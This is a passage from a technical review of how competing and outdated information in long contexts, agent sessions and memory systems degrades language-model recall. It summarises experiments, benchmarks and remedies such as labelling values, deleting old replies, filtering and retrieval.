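Similar requests can also improve an answer, because they show the model what kind of answer the user wants. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, asked six models 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Before each one, they inserted up to 64,000 tokens of other multiple-choice questions and answers, either on science or on subjects such as history and law. The instructions appeared either only at the start of the conversation or both there and just before the final question. The table gives accuracy in per cent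 with the longest histories.

| Model | No history | Science, instructions once | Other subjects, instructions once | Science, instructions repeated | Other subjects, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 35.9 | 34.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.0 | 19.0 | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 34.0 | 12.8 | 47.5 | 43.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 47.3 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 53.4 |
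| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 44.1 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 29.3 | 20.5 | 40.4 | 41.6 |

When the instructions appeared only once, all six models did better after science questions than after questions on other subjects. They did best with no history, so a related history only reduced the loss.

Much of the loss probably came from models failing to follow the instructions. Each question had four options, so random guessing would give 25 per cent. Gemini Flash scored 12.8 per cent after questions on other subjects, which suggests that many of its answers were in an unusable form. Repeating the instructions raised its score to 43.8 per cent and more than halved the gap between the two kinds of history in every model except Gemini Pro, where the gap was already small. A tester who finds that similar requests help should therefore check whether the advantage remains when the instructions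 come directly before the question.

A change of task can do more harm than a change of subject. In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) tested four models that can process images, including GPT-4.1-mini. The history contained up to five examples with correct answers, so the models had no mistakes of their own to imitate. With five examples, switching from a text task to an image task lowered scores by 19 to 43 per cent compared with a history of the same image task, while switching from an image task to a text task lowered them by only 1 to 8 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-VL also lost accuracy in some conditions when the earlier answers had a different format.

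Kawarada and colleagues compared a task switch only with a history of the same task, not with an empty history. Their results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from the switch hurting performance and how much came from the same-task examples improving it. A model that had just seen five correctly answered image questions would have an advantage over one that had seen none.

These losses seem to be the opposite of release from proactive interference, in which people recall more after the category changes. But in those experiments, people kept doing the same task, recalling three words, and only the kind of word changed. Kawarada and colleagues changed the task itself. Hankache and colleagues changed only the subject, which is closer to the human design, but their questions didn't require the model to retrieve anything from the history. Neither study tested whether similar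 items compete at retrieval. Their results show that a comparison between similar and dissimilar requests must keep the task and answer format the same, because the help from matching examples could otherwise hide harm from interference.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

For the clerk's session, a decisive test would compare five versions of one conversation. Each version has invoice 1057 in the same place, with the same correct reply about its total. Each also repeats the instructions just before ending with the same question about that total. Only the nineteen other exchanges differ, and their combined length stays the same.

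| Version | Other exchanges | Earlier replies about them |
|---|---|---|
| A | Totals of invoices 1041 to 1060, except 1057 | All correct |
| B | Prices of nineteen unrelated objects, such as a lamp or a bicycle | All correct |
| C | Same as A | Five wrong |
| D | Same as B | Five wrong |
| E | None, with neutral filler in their place | None |

Versions A and B both ask for amounts in dollars, so the format helps equally in both. If the assistant does worse in version A, the similarity of the requests must be the cause. Interference also predicts that its wrong answers will mostly be totals of other invoices. Version B's context contains the same number of other amounts, so random guessing would produce as many wrong answers taken from elsewhere in the context there.

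If self-conditioning occurs, accuracy should be lower in version C than in A, and lower in D than in B. The wrong replies should not concern invoice 1057, and their figures should appear nowhere else in the context, so that the tester can recognise any that the assistant repeats. Comparing version B with E shows whether a history of dissimilar requests in the same format helps or hurts.

A tester can then replace the unrelated exchanges in version B with invoice exchanges, first one, then five, then all nineteen. This measures the effect of adding similar requests without making the conversation longer. Testing for premature answers requires a separate comparison, because the user never supplies an invoice in pieces in any of the five versions.

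None of the studies described here combines these controls. Sinha and colleagues corrected the earlier replies but did not vary the similarity of the requests. Gupta and colleagues varied similarity, but only within single prompts. Şenol tested whole dialogues, but the summary changed length, updates and errors together.

The experiment needs more conversations than most of these studies used. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent, a tester needs about 700 independent conversations per version. Strong models may also answer every question correctly when the conversation contains only nineteen other exchanges. In that case, the tester should lengthen all versions equally until at least one produces errors.

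## Outdated information in long agent sessions and stored memories

In the clerk's session, most of the competing figures come from the invoices. An agent, a model that works on a task in many steps using tools such as a file reader or test runner, creates many competing items itself. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in coding agents. When the agent opens a file, a copy of the text stays in its context, and later edits change the file but not the copy. Test logs, abandoned plans and notes from earlier sessions accumulate in the same way.

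### One setting, five values

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to stop a payment service from timing out. The time limit is stored in seconds in a settings file and changes four times.

| Step | What happens | Figures that enter the context | Rivals of the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session loads a note from last week that gives the limit | 10 | None |
| 2 | The agent opens the settings file | 10 | None |
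| 3 | The agent plans to try 20 and edits the file; the tests fail | 20, in the plan, the edit and the log | 10 |
| 4 | The agent tries 30; the tests fail | 30, in the edit and the log | 10, 20 |
| 5 | The agent tries 60; the tests pass, and it saves a note | 60, in the edit, the log and the note | 10, 20, 30 |
| 6 | The developer asks for 45, and the agent edits the file | 45, in the request and the edit | 10, 20, 30, 60 |
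| 7 | The developer asks for the same limit in the mobile app, and the agent writes 60 | 60, in the app's settings | 10, 20, 30, 60 |

Once a value is replaced, the old value can interfere with recall of the new one. An edit command often quotes the text it replaces, so step 6 can add another copy of the old value, 60, to the context along with the new value, 45. The saved note also still contains 60, and the next session will load it.

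The agent could make the same mistake without any competition between values. If the developer had changed the limit to 45 in a separate editor, the new value would never have entered the context, and the agent would have needed to read the file again. If the developer had only mentioned that customers give up after 50 seconds, the agent would have had to infer that 60 was too long. Removing old values reduces competition, but it wouldn't supply the new value in the first case or the inference in the second.

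### When the agent never sees the change

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested what happens when something other than the agent edits a document. Agents answered 40 questions from documents in a folder. A program falsified a sentence that the answer depended on, then restored the original after the agent had read the false version. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

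| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A compulsory look at the old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair of the outdated copy | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When the agents had no help, the correct sentence was in the context only if they went back to the file, so interference probably didn't cause most of these errors. After the compulsory comparison, the context contained both versions with labels, but the agents still gave two to nine wrong answers. Competition between the versions could explain these errors, although the agents also took 42 to 76 per cent more steps than with automatic repair, which gave them more chances to go wrong.

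Outdated instructions can cause the same problem. Developers often keep standing instructions for a coding agent in a file that loads at the start of each session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested files that gave an old location for part of the code. When a vague bug report pointed to that part, Claude Haiku used the outdated folder in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku used the outdated folder in 4 runs and Sonnet in 12. In 133 runs that used an outdated path, the agents cited the instruction file beforehand only twice.

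An agent can also follow an old instruction after it has seen the current code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this partly to how the software presents the two. Claude Code introduces the instruction file with an order to follow it exactly, but presents the code as ordinary tool output. The agent may therefore follow the old line because of the authority it is given, not because it is similar to the new one. A tester could check this by moving the same line to an ordinary document.

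### Old and new versions side by side

Agents can also save facts outside the context and search for them later. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) identifies two points where competing memories can interfere. They can keep the right memory out of the search results, or the agent can retrieve the right memory but still not use it.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) isolated the second problem using 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Two memory systems returned the same current statement first for every question, but one also returned older versions. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3 per cent of questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7 per cent with them. GLM-4.6 answered 97.9 per cent correctly without them and 68.4 per cent with them.

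But the statements had no dates, so the models had little evidence of which was current. When Murshed added the year to each statement, Qwen scored 98.3 per cent with both systems, and GLM's gap shrank to 1.5 points. Most of the original loss therefore came from missing information about time. Sorting the search results with the newer statement first lowered Qwen's accuracy by 23 points compared with leaving them unsorted, while reversing that order raised it 14 points above the unsorted score. Qwen probably treated the list as running from old to new.

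Graphiti, a memory system in commercial use, marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and could still return those facts alongside current ones. In a smaller test with 150 facts, Qwen answered 59 per cent of questions correctly from the default results and 89 per cent when the search put valid facts first.

### Similar sessions from one user's history

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tested competition between conversations when no facts had changed. Its 1,717 tasks require plans, summaries or analyses that draw on several earlier conversations, in areas such as personal finance and fitness. In one experiment, the model received all the conversations it needed, mixed with up to 40 others. The others were either similar conversations from the same user's history, which shared words with the needed ones but had a different purpose, or conversations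 from an unrelated area.

Two judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with an answer written from the needed conversations alone. Adding ten similar conversations lowered the score more than adding ten unrelated ones, by 8 points for Qwen3-Max, 10 for Qwen3-235B and 19 for Qwen3-30B. About two similar conversations were enough to lower each model's score by a quarter. This resembles the steep early loss that Gao and colleagues found with hard distractors.

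By the time 40 conversations had been added, unrelated ones lowered Qwen3-Max's score nearly as much as similar ones did. It scored 57 with similar conversations, while all three models scored about 57 to 60 with unrelated ones.

The starting score of 100 came from a light paraphrase of the reference answer rather than a newly written one, so part of the first drop may reflect ordinary variation between answers. This doesn't affect the gap between similar and unrelated conversations. But that gap could partly reflect length, because Qing and colleagues matched the number of added conversations but possibly not the number of tokens.

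### Changes that nobody states

People often mention a change without saying what it replaces. A user who cycles to work every day may later ask how to recover from a broken leg. Even if the user doesn't mention cycling in the second message, an assistant shouldn't suggest a bicycle for next week's commute.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, the later message concerns the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, like the broken leg, the change has a consequence for a different fact. Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the daily bike ride. The third asks for help that depends on the new situation,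 such as a commute plan. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with same-fact scenarios before the slash and consequence scenarios after it.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 |
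| CUPMEM, with GPT-4o-mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 |

Gemini recognised 92 per cent of same-fact changes when asked directly, but when requests assumed the old information was still true, it rejected only 30 per cent of those assumptions. Some scenarios may require too bold an inference. One example treats a scorpion in the user's boot as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, although the user could be on holiday.

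STALE can't show how much of the failure comes from competition, because the old fact is always present and the change is always implicit. A tester could state the change explicitly in the later conversation, such as "I've stopped cycling to work", so that any remaining errors couldn't come from missing the implication. Deleting the old conversation would then show whether the old fact was causing those errors.

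When the memory system LightMem stored new evidence, it also found the old memory in 60.5 per cent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 per cent of those memories as needing an update. This failure of inference leaves both versions to compete in later searches. For direct questions, the old evidence ranked first in 88 per cent of searches and the new evidence in 5 per cent. Ranking can't explain all the failures, though. For requests such as the commute plan, the old evidence ranked first in only 25.5 per cent of searches, yet LightMem failed in 79 per cent of the cases where it had retrieved the new evidence.

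Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to make the inference when new information arrives instead of when a question does. It extracts possible changes from each new conversation, then looks for older memories about the same subject and about other subjects the change could affect. A language model decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. When a question comes, CUPMEM bases the answer on active memories and blocks outdated premises.

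Adding CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 8.7 to 68 per cent. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false premises. On requests that required acting on a change, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM still scored well below Gemini without it. CUPMEM both supplies the inference and stops outdated memories from serving as current facts, so the overall gain doesn't show how much each function contributes.

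### Conclusions that depended on an old fact

If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, an assistant may update the address but keep its restaurant suggestions for Sydney. There are no newer suggestions to confuse with the old ones, so this isn't strictly interference between similar items. The assistant has to work out which conclusions depended on the old address.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link each memory to the conclusions it supports. When new evidence replaces a memory, their program follows the links and marks the dependent conclusions as needing verification or as purely historical. They tested it on 100 cases with six memories each. Each case included one question about the current state, one that assumed the outdated fact, and one about the past.

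PACMI gave 3 wrong answers out of 300, compared with 29 for the best alternative. When Wang and colleagues switched off its tracing of dependent conclusions, errors rose only to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). The evidence that its check for outdated premises helps is much stronger, because switching that off raised errors on the 100 questions with such premises from 3 to 50.

The test also leaves out much of the difficult inference, because annotators supplied the links between memories. A real agent would have to discover that a restaurant suggestion depended on the address. With only six memories per case, the new evidence was in the context for nearly every question, which left little for the tracing to improve. Another method in the comparison rewrote memories in place and correctly answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past.

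### News that arrives after a decision

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant makes the right choice but circumstances change before the user acts on it. At 13:05, the assistant picks a restaurant for 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces substation work that will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50.

If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after time t is e^(−λt). If it changes once every 48 hours on average, information that was correct at 13:05 has an 86 per cent chance of still being correct at 20:30. An assistant can learn of the change only from newer information, which must arrive before it makes its decision.

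Merimi and colleagues tested this with 128 fictional decisions, half of which needed to change. Just before the deadline, a model read each decision alongside the news that a search program had matched to it, then kept or changed its choice. Once decisive news arrived, the models switched in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, so having already made a choice rarely stopped them from changing it. In this task, unlike in STALE's commute question, the model was explicitly asked to reconsider.

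The weaker models more often abandoned good decisions. Given all the related news and nothing else, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 99 per cent of decisions right, Qwen3-235B 70 per cent and Ministral 8B 59 per cent. Qwen and Ministral had the relevant information but drew the wrong conclusion about timing, abandoning all 16 decisions in which a disruption would end before the planned activity began.

Finding the relevant notices was a separate problem. A search based on the wording of each decision found 62 per cent of the decisive notices, since a notice about a substation may never mention the restaurant. Adding all the background facts to the search found all of them but also returned 89 of the 96 misleading notices. When Claude wrote a short list of events that could upset each plan, the search found 92 per cent of the decisive notices and returned only 20 misleading ones.

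### What agent transcripts show

Transcripts show that agents accumulate repeated and outdated material. Zheng and colleagues found that 834 of 3,207 file reads (26 per cent) by Claude Sonnet 4 on a set of programming tasks were of files the agent had already read. *TraceLite* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of tool outputs in runs by GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with another output in the same run. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025), a manual inspection of 100 transcripts from an agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet found useless, redundant or expired information in almost all of them.

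When an agent rereads a file that hasn't changed, the second copy doesn't conflict with the first. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes a logging program that recorded a new version whenever the agent reopened an unchanged file. A tester should compare the contents of the copies before counting them as different versions.

Outdated copies also don't necessarily make the agent fail. Zheng and colleagues replaced them with a single copy of each file, refreshed before every step. On one set of tasks, this cut the average number of steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 45 to 28. Across both sets, its success rate rose only from 28.1 to 29.5 per cent, and the other three models' rates changed by about one point. Agents may often recover from an outdated copy by reading the file again, which takes extra work. The high error rates in STALE and StaleBench therefore shouldn't serve as estimates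 of how often coding sessions fail. An agent is less likely to recover when no test exposes the mistake, as with an outdated saved note about a user's commute.

Studies of failed runs suggest that the importance of outdated information depends on the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in programming and computer use and attributed 69 per cent to faulty actions or planning, so memory errors account for at most 31 per cent if the categories are accurate. But in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), where agents act in simulated surroundings, errors in using memory were the main cause of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on tasks that required tracking changes.

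An agent that fails to use the current value has not necessarily used an old one. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), tool-using agents retrieved memories containing the latest value in 55 episodes but acted on that value in only 30. Counting how often they used an old value instead would show how many of the other 25 episodes were intrusions.

*MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to natural material by including real Wikipedia revisions and GitHub code changes alongside artificial stories and dialogues. Its histories average 86 updates each. Seven systems averaged 47.5 per cent on questions about the latest state but 21 per cent on questions about earlier ones. Tests with word streams showed the opposite, an advantage for first values, but *MINTEval*'s questions about earlier states often require counting back through revisions, and some memory systems overwrite old states.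 A language model wrote the questions about the real histories, so they may not resemble what users ask.

*SWE-chat* (2026) collects coding sessions with real users and covered 707 repositories by September 2026. It records when users correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure, but not what caused the error. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. To measure interference, a researcher would have to find each point where an agent used an outdated value and check whether the current value was already in its context.

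## Ways to reduce interference

### Telling the model what to ignore

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction. Wang and Sun inserted one into their stream of updates to 46 keys, after most of the old values and before most of the final ones. One version told the model to forget all earlier updates to a named key. Others asked the model to pay close attention to what followed, announced a new session, or asked it to work out first which part of the text mattered.

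At 100 updates per key, the instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. The other wordings also had little effect. Models could correctly identify the end of the stream as the location of the answers and still fail to retrieve them.

The instruction to forget also often led models to answer incorrectly with a value from just before it, but only for the keys it named. A tester can check for this by moving the instruction and seeing whether the wrong answers still come from just before it.

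A simulated exchange worked much better. At 120 updates before the end, Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, a made-up reply, and a new request that introduced the remaining updates. With 150 updates per key, Gemini 2.0 Flash became as accurate as it normally was with 30 to 45. This is surprising because the made-up reply gives every key another wrong value. Wang and Sun think the model treats the earlier updates as part of a finished task.

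The exchange makes everything before it harder to use, including some correct answers. In a random stream with 100 updates per key, about three of the 46 final values come before the boundary if the 120 updates are counted across all keys. A developer who can insert a made-up exchange can usually delete the old updates instead, so the exchange is mainly useful when the earlier material has to stay in the context.

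Wang and Sun contrast these results with human performance, but in Muther's experiment an instruction to forget removed only part of the interference. Without human results on the same task, Wang and Sun can't show that models benefit less than people from such instructions. The models they tested also date from before May 2025, and newer ones may follow these instructions better.

Labeling each value may work better than adding an instruction later. When Murshed added a year to each statement in StaleBench, most of the harm from old versions disappeared. This may be because these models process text in order, so a label in front of a value can change that value's address, while an instruction after it can't.

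### Removing the assistant's earlier replies

A developer can also remove competing text, most obviously the assistant's own replies, because the original facts are often in the user's messages. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations with GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. A judge model compared answers based on the full history with answers based on parts of it.

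Answers were often better when a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. Removing all replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot. Of the requests after the first, 36 per cent made sense by themselves and didn't need the history.

Earlier replies also caused errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another such method. The model carried over a UMAP setting into the new code, causing a bug. A second model found carry-over of some kind in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2.

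Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and retested 96 of these cases. The carry-over disappeared in all 96, which they take as evidence that the content of the replies matters more than their length. But a response can't repeat an error from a reply that has been removed, so this result was almost guaranteed. It also doesn't show how many of the new answers were right.

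Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how removing a model's earlier replies affects its task scores. They used conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece, as in the study by Laban and colleagues. After each conversation, they replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577.

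The effect varied widely around this small average. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.13 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by 0.15 on average. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because the models didn't always repeat their answers. On 40 selected conversations, however, Qwen3-14B scored 0.36 higher with the placeholder than when it answered again from the unchanged history.

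Shortening the history doesn't explain the gain. In 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues also tested longer placeholders, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the word count of each original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long placeholders and by 0.069 with the short ones.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got the whole task in one message. On average, 32 per cent of the replacements helped, 11 per cent did harm and the rest made no difference. A reply's distance from the final request didn't predict its effect, so a rule such as "drop everything older than ten turns" wouldn't single out the harmful replies. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to keep the replies. This preserved over 99 per cent of the full history's performance but used 87 per cent of the tokens.

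Programming probably suffers because the replies contain the code that the next step builds on. The clerk's assistant mostly repeats totals that are also in the invoices, so its replies are safer to remove. But if it had drafted a letter to the supplier, removing that reply would remove the only copy, and the assistant might write a new letter when the clerk asked for a small change.

### Removing duplicates and similar passages

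Removing exact duplicates carries less risk because one copy stays in the context. It should help most when an outdated value appears several times. If the five rivals in the earlier attention calculation were copies of the same outdated total, deleting four of them would raise the current total's share of attention from 0.245 to 0.605.

Even deleting exact duplicates can cause errors. For example, the supplier might lower the total of invoice 1057 from $2,315 to $2,290 and later restore it. If a program deletes the last message because it duplicates an earlier one, the latest remaining total is $2,290. Removing near-duplicates is riskier because the clerk's twenty invoices have almost the same wording, so a program that compares only wording might keep invoice 1041 and delete the other nineteen.

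A filter removes hard distractors, which are passages that resemble the question but don't answer it. To test how much this helps, Gao and colleagues shortened contexts from about 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in two ways, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, they started with contexts made up of 80 per cent hard distractors and removed only those. In the second, they started with 20 per cent hard distractors and removed only random Wikipedia passages, so about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors remained throughout.

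Accuracy rose about equally in both series until 47,000 tokens were left. Removing hard distractors gave clearly higher accuracy only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3 per cent of the distractor text in the first series and 97 per cent in the second. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context, unless it removes nearly all the hard distractors.

It is unclear how few hard distractors have to remain before this changes. At 125 tokens per passage, the first series contained about 165 of them at 47,000 tokens and about six at 27,000. Gao and colleagues tested no lengths in between, so the extra benefit could start at 100 hard distractors or at ten.

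The two studies used different text, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Liu's finding that length does little harm. Liu's filler was random or repetitive. Gao and colleagues removed real prose, which can do more harm than such filler, from contexts up to four times as long as Liu's. Liu's most damaging sentences were also true rivals, while a hard distractor only resembles the question.

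In the clerk's 8,000-token session, removing other invoices will therefore probably help more than removing the notice about office parking. In 130,000 tokens of search results, removing clearly unrelated pages may help as much as removing near matches, with less risk of deleting the answer.

### Compaction and memory tools

Many coding assistants already remove text from the context automatically, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, according to Huang and colleagues. These systems can clear tool results and compact the conversation when the context is nearly full. They can also discard the model's reasoning or move such material to files. Users can also clear or compact a conversation themselves. Memory tools store information in separate files, especially information that would be hard to reconstruct, such as a bug fix. Huang and colleagues report no measurements of how well any of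 these tools work.

A tool that compacts the context only when it is nearly full won't help the clerk, whose session takes up less than one per cent of a million-token window. The clerk would have to start compaction by hand. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing what to keep by relevance, instead of compacting only when a length limit is reached.

Their good results with one-sentence summaries may not carry over to compaction. They summarised only the assistant's replies and kept every user message in full, so the clerk's invoices would have stayed in the context. Compaction can also summarise the user's messages and lose the totals. A list of current values, like the verified state summary in Şenol's dialogues, avoids this. But if the list contains a wrong total and replaces the invoices, nothing in the context contradicts it, and the assistant will repeat the error with every question.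 CUPMEM and PACMI mark memories as outdated instead of removing them, so they remain available for questions about the past.

### Searching first and answering second

Another option is to keep the full history outside the model's input and search it for each question. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with 100 questions that each required two documents. The model received either all the documents or a subset chosen by keyword search and kept in the original order. Both conditions used the same questions at every length.

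| Context length | Documents in total | Documents kept | Both needed documents kept | Correct with all documents | Correct after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 232 | 16 | 92% | 65% | 65% |
| 128,000 tokens | 930 | 16 | 86% | 59% | 64% |
| 128,000 tokens | 930 | 64 | 94% | 59% | 62% |
| 256,000 tokens | 1,857 | 16 | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| 256,000 tokens | 1,857 | 128 | 94% | 59% | 64% |
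| 512,000 tokens | 3,711 | 16 | 79% | 57% | 59% |
| 512,000 tokens | 3,711 | 192 | 93% | 57% | 64% |

Up to 32,000 tokens, the search made no measurable difference. At 512,000 tokens, keeping 16 documents raised the score by only two points because the gains and losses largely offset each other. On the 79 questions for which the search kept both documents containing the evidence, removing other documents raised GPT-4.1's correct answers from 47 with the full text to 56. On the other 21 questions, GPT-4.1 got ten right with the full text but only three after the search, which had removed evidence.

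Keeping 192 documents reduced the loss to about two answers while the gain stayed at nine. The selected text was still only about 25,000 tokens. The test had 100 questions, so the overall improvement of seven points could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Even so, the results suggest keeping more documents as the collection grows.

A keyword search also struggles when the question and the evidence use different words. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks passages using the model's internal states. It leaves the model unchanged and trains fewer than 500,000 additional parameters to rank the evidence above hard distractors. The model then answers from the highest-ranked passages.

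Searching for relevant passages first, instead of reading everything, raised the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano from 1 to 25 per cent at 128,000 tokens on a test whose questions share no keywords with the evidence. Keeping more passages raised accuracy at first, because the evidence was more likely to be among them, but then lowered it by adding more distractors. From about 32,000 tokens, searching first also required less computation than reading everything.

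### When a filter misses the answer

Suppose a filter keeps three of the clerk's twenty invoices but leaves out the right one 5 per cent of the time. When the filter keeps the right invoice, the assistant gives the correct total 99 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the assistant can't work out the total. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the assistant does without the filter. If it answers 70 per cent of questions correctly from the full session, the filter reduces errors per 1,000 questions from 300 to about 60. If it already answers 98 per cent correctly, the filter increases them from 20 to about 60.

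About 50 of the 60 remaining errors occur because the needed invoice is missing from the filtered text, so a better model couldn't avoid them. They can look like interference, because the assistant may give the total of one of the three invoices it received. The developer can tell the difference by searching the filtered text for $2,315.

The developer can recover some of the loss by telling the assistant to report when an invoice is missing, then repeating the question with the full session. If the assistant reports the missing invoice in 40 of the 50 cases and answers 70 per cent of those correctly on the second attempt, 28 more answers are correct and accuracy rises to about 97 per cent.

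Filtering is riskier for questions that need several invoices. If the filter misses each invoice independently 5 per cent of the time, it will include all ten invoices needed for a sum in only about 60 per cent of cases. For such questions, a program should select the invoices by their exact numbers.

Ghaffari and colleagues also describe the trade-off with a formula, but it gives only an upper limit on accuracy. The miss rate is added to that limit because the proof allows for every answer given without evidence to be correct. A filter that misses more evidence therefore gets a higher limit, so the formula can't show how much the missing evidence reduces accuracy. Multiplying the two probabilities, as in the clerk's example, shows that reduction.

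### Training a model to copy its evidence

A model can also retrieve evidence while it reasons, which helps when it doesn't know at the start what it will need. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a long list of keys and values. The models retrieved a value much less accurately when they had to solve a math problem to find out which key to look up. They often solved the problem correctly and then gave the wrong value.

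Whitecross and Rahimi trained two such models to open a marked quotation whenever they needed evidence. Inside the quotation, the software let the models write only words that continued an exact passage from the earlier text. The researchers rewarded both the right answer and the right quotation, and they included distractors in the training examples that resembled the question in wording or meaning.

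The version based on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on examples of at most 10,000 tokens, scored 82.9 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of long-context tests. The original model scored 66.8. Without the reward for correct quotations, the average score on Whitecross and Rahimi's own tasks fell from 71.3 to 65.5. Without the restriction on wording, the average fell only to 69.4, but accuracy at looking up a value after a mathematics problem dropped from 93 to 72 per cent.

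Exact copying prevents invented figures within the quotation, but the model can still quote the wrong item, as the clerk's assistant would if it copied $1,840 from invoice 1047 by mistake. The Llama version also quoted less often at 96,000 tokens and above, where its accuracy fell too. A developer can check for both problems because the output shows whether the model quoted anything and what it quoted. The Llama version's summarising score also fell from 39 to 31.

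These results don't show how much the hard distractors in training contributed, because Whitecross and Rahimi removed the quotation reward and the restriction on wording in separate tests but never removed the distractors. Ghaffari and colleagues propose a training method that would push the attention scores of distractors below those of the evidence, but they didn't train a model with it.

### Weakening old values inside the model

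*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes a more direct change called SleepGate, inspired by how sleep may weaken unneeded memories. SleepGate marks an item as possibly outdated when a later item seems to concern the same thing. A small network then gives each item a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the item's unnormalised attention weight by r⁵. A score of 0.5 reduces that weight to about 3 per cent of its original value.

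Xie tested SleepGate on a model with 793,344 parameters, about ten thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. The data were artificial, and each test had one key. The model gave the latest value in at least 97 per cent of cases with 2, 5 or 10 updates, but in only 73.5 per cent with 15 and 16.5 per cent with 30. With 30 updates, it returned an old value in 62 per cent of cases.

Without SleepGate, the same small model got only 8 per cent right even when the key had a single value and nothing competed with it. The model had apparently not learned the task, so the comparison can't show how much SleepGate reduced interference.

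Xie suggests that small amounts of attention to 29 old values may add up. But if all 30 values match the question equally well and the latest has a retention score of 1, the combined weight of the old values reaches that of the latest only if their retention scores average about 0.5. For that to happen, the network must have failed to classify many of them as outdated.

Because each test used only one key, it is also unknown whether SleepGate can distinguish an update from a similar item. It might treat invoice 1058 as a newer version of invoice 1057 and weaken the total for 1057, which is still valid. The assistant would then do well on recent invoices and badly on older ones.

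### Choosing a remedy

Once a check of the log confirms that the right value was in the context, the remedy should depend on the type of error. Deleting old values requires a program that can identify the current ones. Labels or a search may be better if the user also asks about past values.

| Pattern of failure | Remedy to try first | Main cost | Sign that the remedy is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
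| The assistant gives an old value that nobody needs any more | Delete it, or supply a list of current values | Questions about the past lose their evidence | The same wrong figure returns every time |
| The assistant gives an old value that must stay in the context | Put a date or "replaced" in front of it | Someone has to keep the labels correct | The answer matches a value with the wrong label |
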